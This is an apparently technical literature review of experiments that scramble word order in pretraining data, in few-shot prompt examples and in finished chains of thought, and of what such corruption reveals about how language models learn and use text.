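Abdou and colleagues also fine-tuned the full-sized models on harder tasks. The table shows F1 for MultiRC and ReCoRD and accuracy for the other tasks, with retained benefit calculated as before.

| Task | Normal text | Words shuffled | No position embeddings | Words drawn by frequency | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 89% |
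| Filling a gap from a passage (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 31.0 | 71% |
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 65% |
| Does a word have the same sense twice? (WiC) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 56% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 | 66.7 | 52% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 36% |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 65.1 | None |

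Performance dropped most on the pronoun tasks. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only word order shows who did the explaining, so if the words are shuffled, a reader cannot tell who failed to convince whom.

Abdou and colleagues group COPA with MultiRC as tasks where shuffling did little harm, because the COPA score fell by only 1.9 points. But normal pretraining added only 5.5 points over the floor on COPA, so shuffling removed about a third of the benefit. On ReCoRD, the score fell by 12.4 points, but a larger share of the benefit remained.

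Part of the original conclusion still holds. On the GLUE tasks, pretraining on shuffled sentences gives most of the benefit of pretraining on normal ones, as long as the model is then fine-tuned on text in normal order. That benefit may not come from word co-occurrence alone, because the shuffled corpus still contained traces of word order. The result also does not extend to tasks that depend on who did what to whom.

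Later work also casts doubt on one of Sinha and colleagues' findings about grammar. They had trained a parser on the models' representations to find which words were grammatically linked, and it got 69 per cent of the links right for the word-shuffled model against 80 for the normal one. But it also got 74 per cent right for the model trained on randomly drawn words instead of real sentences, so the parser had evidently learned much of the grammar itself. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) used a different method on the word-shuffled model and recovered at most 9.3 per cent of the links, compared with 81.5 per cent for BERT-base. The two models differ in design, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

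Some training data is useful only because of its order. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) pretrained models on artificial sequences generated by five kinds of procedure, then fine-tuned them to predict lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fats). Shuffling the tokens within each sequence removed the whole benefit of pretraining for all five, although the token counts were unchanged. Shuffled English text remains informative because the words that appear together reflect facts about the world.

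### Sentences where only order gives the answer

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, tested whether normal pretraining teaches a model to follow word order when the nouns suggest a different event, as in "The onion chopped the chef". They used the ordinary pretrained BERT and GPT-2 and did not train models on scrambled text.

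They trained small classifiers, one for each layer, to tell from a noun's internal representation whether the noun was the subject or the object of its verb. For typical sentences, the classifiers were accurate from the earliest layer, where a representation mostly reflects the word itself. For atypical sentences, they were accurate only from the middle layers on. Averaging over all sentences would have hidden this difference, because typical sentences are far more common.

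Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped the subject and object of real sentences, which leaves the bag of words unchanged. In the higher layers, the classifiers correctly labelled the same noun as object in the original and subject in the swapped version. The classifiers could have been following a simple rule that subjects come early, so the researchers also trained and tested classifiers on sentences shuffled so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy on untypical sentences fell almost to chance even though each word stayed near its original position, which indicates that the models had represented fairly exact relations between words.

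The finding helps reconcile the two earlier studies. Ordered pretraining teaches a model to use word order, but this affects a score only if enough test items have misleading words. Papadimitriou and colleagues did not run the same swapped sentences through the models pretrained on shuffled text, but doing so would be useful.

### Are shuffled languages harder to learn?

Other studies measure how well a model learns to predict the scrambled text itself. They respond to the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors, who claimed in 2023 that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily, and argued that we can therefore learn little from them about how people learn language.

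Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, trained GPT-2 small from scratch on English and on altered versions of it, with five runs for each. Some versions shuffled the tokens in a new random order for each sentence. Others applied the same order to all sentences of the same length, shuffled tokens within windows of three, five or ten tokens, or moved every second token to the front. Other versions reversed tokens, or placed a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural four tokens or four words after the verb.

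Perplexity was highest for fresh random shuffles, followed by the fixed orders for each length and then the local shuffles, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Normal English always had lower perplexity than any of these shuffles. Reversed text came much closer to its control. Misplacing the verb markers barely changed perplexity, although in a test of the markers themselves, the model predicted them better in their natural place.

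Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the closeness of related words. Someya, Svete and colleagues tested this in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) using m-local entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given the m − 1 symbols before it. Languages with higher m-local entropy were harder to learn for both Transformers, the family that includes GPT-2, and LSTMs, an older kind of network. This would explain why shuffling within small windows does less damage than shuffling within large ones, and why reversal, which keeps neighbours together, does so little.

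Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the hardest languages were bound to be hard for models to learn. When each sentence is shuffled afresh at random, there is no order to learn, and the shuffle adds about 29 bits of randomness (log₂(12!)) to a sentence of twelve different words, or 2.4 bits per word. A fixed order for each sentence length is learnable in principle, but it amounts to a different language for every length. They place more weight on the altered languages that models learned almost as easily as English.

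Two studies extended the comparison beyond English and reached different conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages. Each language was easier for the model than all its scrambled versions, except that Italian with neighbouring tokens swapped scored slightly but not significantly better than normal Italian. They also point out that GPT-2 processes text from left to right, without information about a sentence's final length, which makes length-dependent orders especially hard. Normal and scrambled text were less well separated across languages. For example, English shuffled in windows of three had lower perplexity than normal Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

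Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six alterations of each. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Natural text was easier in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine when it reversed the sentence or exchanged the first and third tokens. The last two alterations preserve most of the regularity in a text, so pooling them with shuffles makes the overall count hard to interpret. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokeniser and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues, which they acknowledge could have affected the outcome.

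Results are least consistent for reversed text. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small reached a final loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. This gap is far larger than the other studies found, but it comes from a single training run on each type of text.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on scrambled English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the scrambled text than on the matching unscrambled text. For most alterations, this gap is smaller in larger models.

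| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Every second token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed order for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Fresh random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

The gap was smaller in larger models when the scramble followed a rule, but larger in the bigger Qwen models when it didn't. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models master impossible languages by relying on meaning more than grammar. However, the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they could adapt their knowledge of English to a new order. The experiment doesn't show that a large model would learn a scrambled language as easily from scratch.

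The perplexities are also suspiciously low. The largest Qwen model had a perplexity of 3.44 on randomly shuffled text, or 1.8 bits per token. That is fewer bits per token than it takes to specify a random order of twelve different tokens. Either the sentences were very short or the calculation included easily predicted tokens such as padding, which would make every gap look smaller than it was.

Researchers also disagree about what any of these rankings could prove. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ordering arbitrary, because linguists have no settled theory of which languages are impossible or of degrees of impossibility. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked with Kallini on the original study, now say that the useful question is which alterations cause difficulty and what this reveals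 about a learner's biases. They add that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language.

On balance, thorough shuffles make language harder for small models to learn, though part of the difficulty is randomness that no model could predict. This is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' results, because a model can predict shuffled text poorly and still learn enough about its words to classify film reviews after fine-tuning.

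### Verbs and nouns

Shuffling may also affect verbs more than some other kinds of word, because the situation in which someone says "think" or "want" often reveals little about the verb's meaning. According to the syntactic bootstrapping hypothesis, children work out verb meanings partly from sentence structure. In "Abigail [verb] Betty", for example, the verb probably describes something Abigail does to Betty.

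Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, tested whether language models do something similar. They trained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models from scratch on about 10 million tokens of speech addressed to children, with five runs per condition. In one version of the data, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, they kept the word order and the main verb but replaced the surrounding content words with others of the same part of speech, so that "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built".

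RoBERTa then had to fill in the missing verb in about 110,000 ordinary sentences, and GPT-2 had to give the original sentence a higher probability than copies with a different verb. Shuffling harmed both models' performance more than replacing words did, and it did more harm on mental verbs such as "think" than on physical ones. On nouns, replacing words did more harm than shuffling.

The test sentences were in normal order, which put the models trained on shuffled text at a disadvantage. That could explain the verb result, but not why nouns showed the opposite pattern. The contrast between verbs and nouns is therefore stronger evidence than either result alone. It also suggests that a benchmark whose questions can be answered from a few topical nouns will underestimate what a model loses by training on shuffled text.

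### Alignment with brain data

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, used a similar pair of manipulations but a different score, which compares a language model with the brain. Researchers give the model the sentences that people read in a scanner, then fit a regression that predicts the brain responses from the model's internal activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on held-out sentences.

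Parra trained GPT-2 small three times on each of four versions of a set of simple English stories: the original, one with the words shuffled within sentences, one with each content word replaced by another drawn from the same part of speech, and one with both changes. The brain data came from six people reading 243 sentences.

| | Content words intact | Content words redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **Order intact** | 0.107 | 0.100 |
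| **Order shuffled** | 0.103 | 0.096 |

Neither manipulation alone lowered the score significantly (p = 0.38 for shuffling and 0.14 for redrawing). In a separate control, Parra replaced every content word with an invented one, using the same invented word each time the original recurred. This preserves all patterns of co-occurrence and order. The score was 0.115, not significantly different from 0.107 (p = 0.12).

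Three runs per condition are too few to establish that brain alignment doesn't depend on word order or familiar words. The p-value for shuffling implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.007 to 0.015 for the drop in alignment score. In Parra's main experiment, which averaged over more layers, training on English raised the score by about 0.057 over untrained networks. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight improvement under shuffling to a loss of about a quarter of the gain from training. For redrawn words, the upper limit on the loss is nearer a third.

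Parra makes the same point about the invented words: "a comparable endpoint is not an equivalence test". Researchers would need a dozen or more runs per condition to have a good chance of confirming equivalence, even if the true loss were zero. This assumes that a negligible loss means less than a tenth of the benefit of training, and that runs vary as much as these p-values suggest. More runs would still not show whether the result holds for other readers or sentences, because the confidence interval reflects only the variation between training runs.

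## Corrupting the worked examples in a prompt

Few-shot prompting places several solved examples before the question a model has to answer. Each example gives a question and its answer, sometimes with a rationale between them. When the examples improve the model's answers, researchers call this in-context learning.

An experimenter can fill the worked examples with wrong labels or bad arithmetic but leave the test question and its correct answer unchanged. This avoids the marking problem that shuffled questions create. The model still writes its own reasoning about the test question, so these experiments differ from ones that damage that reasoning or test its faithfulness.

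### Wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 labelled examples per prompt, then replaced each label with one picked at random from the possible labels. The models ranged from 774 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points across as many as 26 datasets, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

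When a task has two possible labels, about half of the randomly assigned ones are correct by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tested a smaller group of datasets with every label wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 trained to learn from examples, kept 92 per cent of the examples' benefit on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

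Other changes did more harm. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Giving texts without labels, or labels without texts, worked about as poorly as giving no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what the texts look like and how to lay out an answer. The models had already learned in pretraining that praise goes with "positive".

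Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that these averages hide large differences between tasks. Their main ratio is the drop in performance from random labels divided by the gain from correctly labelled examples over none, which is 1 − R with a no-example floor. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. The average slope over 17 classification datasets was 0.309, so changing every label from correct to wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. The slope reached 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset.

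Corrupting labels in an unbalanced dataset also changes how common each label is, which could explain part of that effect. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the examples in such datasets, the average slope was still 0.189 for one model and 0.308 for another. They also found that slopes below 0.1 mostly came from tasks on which the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels. Those low slopes are not evidence that labels are unimportant, because the correct labels hardly helped on those tasks.

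In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Random labels contain no rule, so a model can only rely on what it already knows, whereas a model that learns the reversed rule will call good reviews "negative" and score below 50 per cent against the true answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent on average, so it followed the reversed rule on more than three quarters of the items. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest of the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. A small loss with random labels therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to learn from labels.

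Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, made it harder for models to reverse labels. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell as low as 31 per cent, while that of its instruction-tuned version never fell clearly below chance. Later findings differ on how large a model must be to learn changed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters learned reassigned labels on some tasks, whereas *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) has the subtitle "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels".

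### Wrong steps, disorder and irrelevance

Examples that include rationales can be damaged in more ways. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002 on 800 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. The prompt had eight examples, all damaged in the same way. The table paraphrases the rationales for one of them, in which Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The floor, a prompt with the same questions and answers but no rationales, scored 15.4 per cent.

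| Version | Rationale in the example | Accuracy | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, leaving 74 − 35 = 39. | 48.5% | 100% |
| Invalid steps | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. As 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39 left. | 39.5% | 73% |
| Out of order | They ate 32 + 42 = 74 and had 32 left. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35, making 42. The answer is 39. | 23.1% | 23% |
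| Off topic | Patricia is donating 19 inches of hair and wants to keep 31, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 11.0% | −13% |

Invalid examples did worse than valid ones, though they kept most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues say invalid examples keep 80 to 90 per cent of performance, but that figure compares raw scores without subtracting the floor. They also think a systematic difference between valid and invalid examples is unlikely, partly because the invalid examples did better on 62 of the 196 problems where the two conditions disagreed. The valid examples did better on the other 134, and McNemar's test on that split gives 26.4, far above the threshold for significance.

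When the model reached a correct answer after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid, so it had not copied the bad logic. After off-topic examples, however, 15 of the 20 rationales that Wang and colleagues inspected were about something other than the question. The model was imitating the examples, in which an answer about hair followed a question about chocolates. The off-topic examples also ended in wrong answers to their questions, while seven of the eight invalid examples ended in the right answer. Examples in which only the story was changed, with the numbers and the answer intact, kept 53 per cent of the benefit.

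If an example with wrong reasoning doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model didn't need to learn the reasoning from that example. It may still reason well about the question it has to answer, and in this experiment the valid steps in its own solutions suggest that it does.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's *Text and Patterns* (2022) found similar results on GSM8K with a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, which scored 10.1 per cent without rationales and 27.4 per cent with intact ones. Rationales with false sums such as "5 + 3 = 7" kept 83 per cent of that gain. Rationales with each sentence rearranged in the manner of Yoda ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") kept 76 per cent, so disorder within sentences did much less harm here than disordered steps did in Wang and colleagues' test. Rationales whose people and objects didn't match the question kept only 38 per cent of the gain, and equations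 without words kept none of it.

False statements reduced accuracy from 93.7 to 46.0 per cent on another of their tasks, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. That is well below the 71.1 per cent without rationales. The correct answer is "yes" when the athlete's sport matches the activity, so the model may have learned a misleading rule from examples that name the wrong sport but still answer "yes".

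GSM8K might be too easy a test, so Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because earlier models did worse on them than people. They wrote three invalid examples for each task, all with correct final answers. One simplified a logical expression on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. On average, OpenAI's Codex did slightly worse with invalid rationales than with valid ones and better than with none, although the ranking varied between tasks. They also found that the published examples for at least three tasks already contained errors, such as multiplying −61 by −3 and getting 123 instead of 183.

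### Signalling a task or teaching a method

A worked example can signal a task the model already knows, by showing what kind of question to expect and how to set out the answer. It can also supply a procedure that the model would not otherwise use. Wrong steps should matter a great deal if the model relies on the example for the procedure, but little if it already knows the task.

Addition in base 9 is closer to the second. It uses only the digits 0 to 8, so the sum of 6 and 7 is written 14, meaning one nine and four ones. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three worked examples of it. Each rationale had eight correct steps, and the experimenters added irrelevant or wrong steps without removing any. An irrelevant step might list the Earth's oceans, and a wrong one might add a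 number that had no place in the sum.

| Examples | Accuracy | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 0% |
| Three correct examples | 46.4% | 100% |
| Two irrelevant steps added to each | 39.3% | 82% |
| Six irrelevant steps added to each | 26.6% | 49% |
| Rationales exchanged among the three | 34.5% | 70% |
| Two wrong steps added to each | 23.2% | 41% |
| Six wrong steps added to each | 6.0% | −3% |

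Here wrong steps did more harm than irrelevant ones, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result. Swapping the rationales did comparatively little harm, probably because each still demonstrated base-9 addition correctly with different numbers. Adding more examples didn't help when they were badly corrupted. With six wrong steps in each, one example gave 11.3 per cent and five gave 5.7 per cent.

The distinction doesn't explain everything. Zhou and colleagues also tested the translation of commands into sequences of actions, where correct examples raised accuracy from 8.8 to 32.7 per cent. The model evidently needed those examples, yet wrong and irrelevant steps did about equal harm, with averages of 26.0 and 25.4 per cent. On family relationships, correct examples raised GPT-3.5's score only from 40.0 to 45.7 per cent, so it had little to learn from them, but wrong steps lowered its score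 to 32.8, below what it achieved with no examples.

The two studies also damaged the text differently. Wang and colleagues replaced the useful steps with various mistakes, while Zhou and colleagues kept those steps and added errors among them. A fairer comparison would use one model and apply the same damage to a familiar and an unfamiliar task.

### Replications on newer models

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, also corrupted the worked examples in prompts for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They shuffled all the words of the examples, or replaced half or all of the words with "XXX". Most of these changes reduced accuracy only slightly on GSM8K and the harder MATH collection. But the intact examples hardly helped either, since a plain instruction to reason step by step usually worked as well or better. With so little benefit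 to lose, the small drops in accuracy don't show whether the meaning of the examples mattered.

Examples had seemed to help such models partly because common scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer, while the instruction told the model to put its answer in a box. Examples led the model to finish in the expected way. The advantage disappeared once Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box, though older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from examples.

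The error counts in Cheng and colleagues' study cast doubt on their suggestion that strong models ignore the examples. Of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 92 wrong only when it had no examples and 91 wrong only when it had eight. Accuracy was almost identical, but the outcome changed on 183 questions. Any change to a prompt might cause some of these differences, so a control with irrelevant text of the same length is needed to show how much depends on what the examples contain.

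The number of examples matters too. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. With four or five examples, wrong answers or wrong rationales made little difference, as in 2022. With 40, either one cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and on questions about dates. The wrong rationales for GSM8K always swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, so 40 of them may teach the model a consistent rule, which eight unrelated mistakes cannot do.

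Yang and colleagues also put intact examples from other tasks, such as sports questions, before GSM8K problems. The models still answered the math problems, and some of these prompts worked almost as well as matching examples. This suggests that irrelevant rationales hurt performance so much in Wang and colleagues' test because each one ignored its own question. An example about another subject can still show a model how to answer the question it is given.

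Correct examples can also hurt performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, can copy steps from an example that shares words with the question. In one case, the example and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8. The example used a trick for making two four-digit numbers nearly equal, and the model misapplied it to a question about divisibility by 22. Scrambling such an example could raise the score by making the model less likely to copy from it.

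Most of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in these replications date from 2024, and a few are older. Stronger models released since then probably need worked examples even less for school mathematics, so corrupting a few examples would be a poor test of how those models reason. Unfamiliar procedures and reversed labels make better tests because the model has to learn something from the examples.

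## Reordering a finished chain of thought

A model given corrupted examples can still reason properly about the question. To test whether the order of that reasoning matters, researchers have to corrupt the reasoning itself, usually after the model has finished writing it. As in Wang and Wei's design, one model (the generator) writes a chain of thought, and the same model or another (the reader) answers from a shuffled copy.

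Even if the egg solution's sentences are shuffled so that it begins "So 31 eggs remain", the generator has already done the multiplication and subtraction, and the reader only has to identify which number is the answer. The outcome depends largely on whether the reader is allowed to write anything before it answers and whether the chain contains the answer.

### Forced answers and free generation

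*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* reports that OLMo-3.1-32B, given no chain, scored 28 per cent on AIME 2025 when it could write freely before answering and 0 when it had to answer at once. A model reading a useless chain can therefore make up for it by redoing some of the reasoning if it is allowed to write freely, and the final score doesn't show how much it redid.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show that a model free to continue a damaged chain can often recover, so its final answer can hide the damage. They took correct chains from nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each one off at five points from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through, and damaged it at the cut, for example by replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, filling it with random characters or adding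 a wrong step. The model then continued each damaged chain eight times. In most cases the majority of the continuations still reached the right answer, and larger models recovered more reliably.

The damage mostly affected the length of the chains. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could make them more than 200 per cent longer, as the models expressed doubt ("wait", "let me check") and corrected themselves. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all nine models had solved, so the models were recovering on questions well within their ability. Experiments that let the model generate text after reading the altered input should report the length of its output as well as its accuracy.

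Forcing an immediate answer avoids this problem, but the test then measures only what a reader can extract in a few tokens from a finished text.

### Words, short phrases and sentences

Wang and Wei tested eight pairs of generator and reader, with 1,500 questions per condition on the multiple-choice tests. The table shows two of the pairs, which they label D and H. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge with up to ten options, and MATH-Hard contains difficult mathematics problems with open-ended answers. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy, with the retained benefit in brackets.

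| What the reader received | Pair D, MMLU-Pro | Pair D, MATH-Hard | Pair H, MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.9 (0%) | 11.8 (0%) | 7.3 (0%) |
| Words shuffled | 69.6 (57%) | 36.8 (41%) | 28.3 (30%) |
| Two-word blocks shuffled | 75.9 (76%) | 49.5 (62%) | 40.2 (47%) |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3 (83%) | 57.3 (75%) | 43.7 (52%) |
| Five-word blocks shuffled | 81.3 (92%) | 65.7 (89%) | 58.0 (73%) |
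| Eight-word blocks shuffled | 83.1 (97%) | 70.2 (97%) | 62.7 (80%) |
| Twenty-word blocks shuffled | 83.8 (99%) | 71.7 (99%) | 73.7 (96%) |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 (98%) | 70.8 (98%) | 79.7 (104%) |
| Intact rationale | 84.2 (100%) | 72.3 (100%) | 76.7 (100%) |

In the first column, the intact rationale adds 34.3 points. A rationale with shuffled words adds 19.7 points, or 57 per cent as much, and one with shuffled sentences adds 33.6 points, or 98 per cent as much.

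The order of whole sentences therefore hardly mattered to the reader. On MMLU-Pro, shuffling them lowered accuracy in all eight pairs, by 0.1 to 2.7 points, so the loss is small but probably not zero. On MATH-Hard, shuffling slightly raised accuracy in four pairs and slightly lowered it or left it unchanged in the other four. Most of these differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are around 4 points because Wang and Wei used fewer questions there.

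Word order mattered much more, though its effect varied by pair. On MMLU-Pro, shuffling the words preserved between 41 and 78 per cent of the benefit.

To measure how far short phrases make up for this loss, Wang and Wei use gap recovery. It takes the word-shuffled score as the floor and the sentence-shuffled score as the ceiling. If A_n is the accuracy with blocks of n words,

G(n) = (A_n − A_words) / (A_sentences − A_words).

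For pair D on MMLU-Pro, three-word blocks recover (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7/13.9, or 0.63, of the gap. Wang and Wei also report the smallest block that recovers at least half the gap, which on MMLU-Pro was two or three words for every pair. On MATH-Hard it was three words for four of the pairs and five words for the rest, including pair H, where three-word blocks recovered 0.30 of the gap and five-word blocks 0.58. Wang and Wei suggest that mathematics needs longer blocks because the useful evidence combines quantities, operators and intermediate results. For example, "36 − 5 = 31" is five words long when split at spaces.

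For pair D on MMLU-Pro, recovery rises roughly in step with the share of neighbouring words that stay together. In a long text, two-word blocks keep about half of neighbouring words together, three-word blocks two thirds and five-word blocks four fifths. The recoveries are close to these shares, at 0.45, 0.63 and 0.84, so three words is not a special length at which meaning returns.

Like retained benefit, gap recovery is unstable when the gap is small. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, one pair scored 92.4 per cent with shuffled words and 93.0 with shuffled sentences. It scored 92.9 with two-word blocks, a recovery of 0.83, and 92.7 with three-word blocks, a recovery of 0.50. The margin of error on each score is 1.3 percentage points, more than twice the 0.6-point gap.

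Wang and Wei tested several simpler explanations. They removed explicit statements of the answer, in case the reader was copying it. They replaced the rationale with Wikipedia text to see whether general context was enough. They also scrambled the question stems to check whether the reader tolerates any shuffled input, in which case the result would not be specific to rationales. They conclude that none of these explanations accounts for most of the effect.

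The paper's explanation, "local co-occurrence activation", is that the words of a rationale and their immediate neighbours activate the relevant knowledge in the model reading it. Two further analyses support this. The advantage of three-word blocks over shuffled words arises mostly in the early and middle layers of the network, and the stretches of text that most influence the answer are short, averaging as little as 2.22 tokens.

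This is a reasonable account of the reader, though the word "activation" fits some of the data better than the rest. A reader that scores 49.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro without a rationale may well have learned the relevant facts and need only a reminder. The reader in pair H solved 7.3 per cent of the MATH-Hard problems without a rationale and 76.7 per cent with one. A reminder is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The rationale more likely supplied results that the reader could not have computed when answering immediately.

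### Mathematics, code and science questions

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* used larger readers and much longer chains. Its three main models, OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), answered AIME problems, CodeElo programming problems, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. According to the abstract, shuffling the lines of a chain lowers scores by less than half a percentage point.

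That figure and the high scores after a word shuffle both come from AIME. On CodeElo, shuffling lines lowered two of the three models' scores by 7 to 10 points. The table shows results for OLMo and for its version before instruction tuning.

| Chain given to the reader | AIME, untuned | AIME, tuned | CodeElo, untuned | CodeElo, tuned | GPQA, untuned | GPQA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.3% | 78.0% | 53.2% | 55.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% |
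| Lines shuffled | 78.7% | 78.0% | 37.9% | 46.3% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Words shuffled within each line | 78.3% | 72.0% | 35.0% | 3.9% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Words shuffled throughout | 78.3% | 77.7% | 9.9% | 0.25% | 50.5% | 48.0% |
| No chain | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

The benefit of a chain of thought here is the tuned model's improvement over its score with no chain. When the chain's lines are out of order, the model keeps all of this benefit on AIME, 89 per cent on GPQA and 80 per cent on CodeElo. When the words are shuffled throughout the chain, it keeps nearly all of the benefit on AIME and 55 per cent on GPQA, but does worse on CodeElo than with no chain.

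The form of the answer probably explains much of this. An AIME answer is a single whole number, so shuffling lines or words leaves it intact. The answer to a programming problem is an entire program, and if the chain contains a draft, its lines work only in a particular order. A model that has to answer immediately must restore that order as it writes.

The researchers also conclude that tolerance of disorder comes from pretraining, because the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo score almost the same on shuffled AIME chains. The code results don't support such a simple explanation. With the words within each line shuffled, the untuned version kept 60 per cent of the chain's benefit, while the tuned version fell below its no-chain score. Tuning evidently changed how the model handles disordered text, but the AIME scores didn't show this because those problems were too easy to answer from a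 finished chain.

AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The tuned model did worse with words shuffled within lines (72.0 per cent) than with words shuffled throughout (77.7), although shuffling throughout destroys more order. Differences of that size on this test are weak evidence of how much information a shuffle removed.

### Answer leakage

A finished chain of thought usually contains its answer. In one example from *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, the problem asks for the sum of all number bases in which one numeral divides another. The chain includes the calculation "21+49 = 70", followed by a check, and gives 70 as the result seven times in total. Shuffling the lines leaves all seven statements intact.

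In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "answer leakage" for the point at which a chain first states the correct answer. To measure its effect, they had four weaker models read chains written by three stronger ones. They cut each chain into ten segments and gave the readers the first segment, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the reader had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

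On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, readers that had to answer immediately from a partial chain of thought usually became correct only once the answer had appeared in it. Among the cases where the generator was right and the reader was right at least once, 94.5 per cent of the first correct answers came at or after that point. When readers could continue reasoning, 88 per cent of the first correct answers came before it. Partial chains that did not yet contain the answer therefore rarely let a reader answer immediately, but they often gave it enough to finish the problem.

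Cheng and colleagues detected leaks on AIME by searching the chain for the correct answer as a standalone number. That number can appear by coincidence before the model has solved the problem, which would make some leaks seem earlier than they were. This error would raise the 94.5 per cent figure and lower the 88 per cent one, so unfinished reasoning may contribute slightly more than reported.

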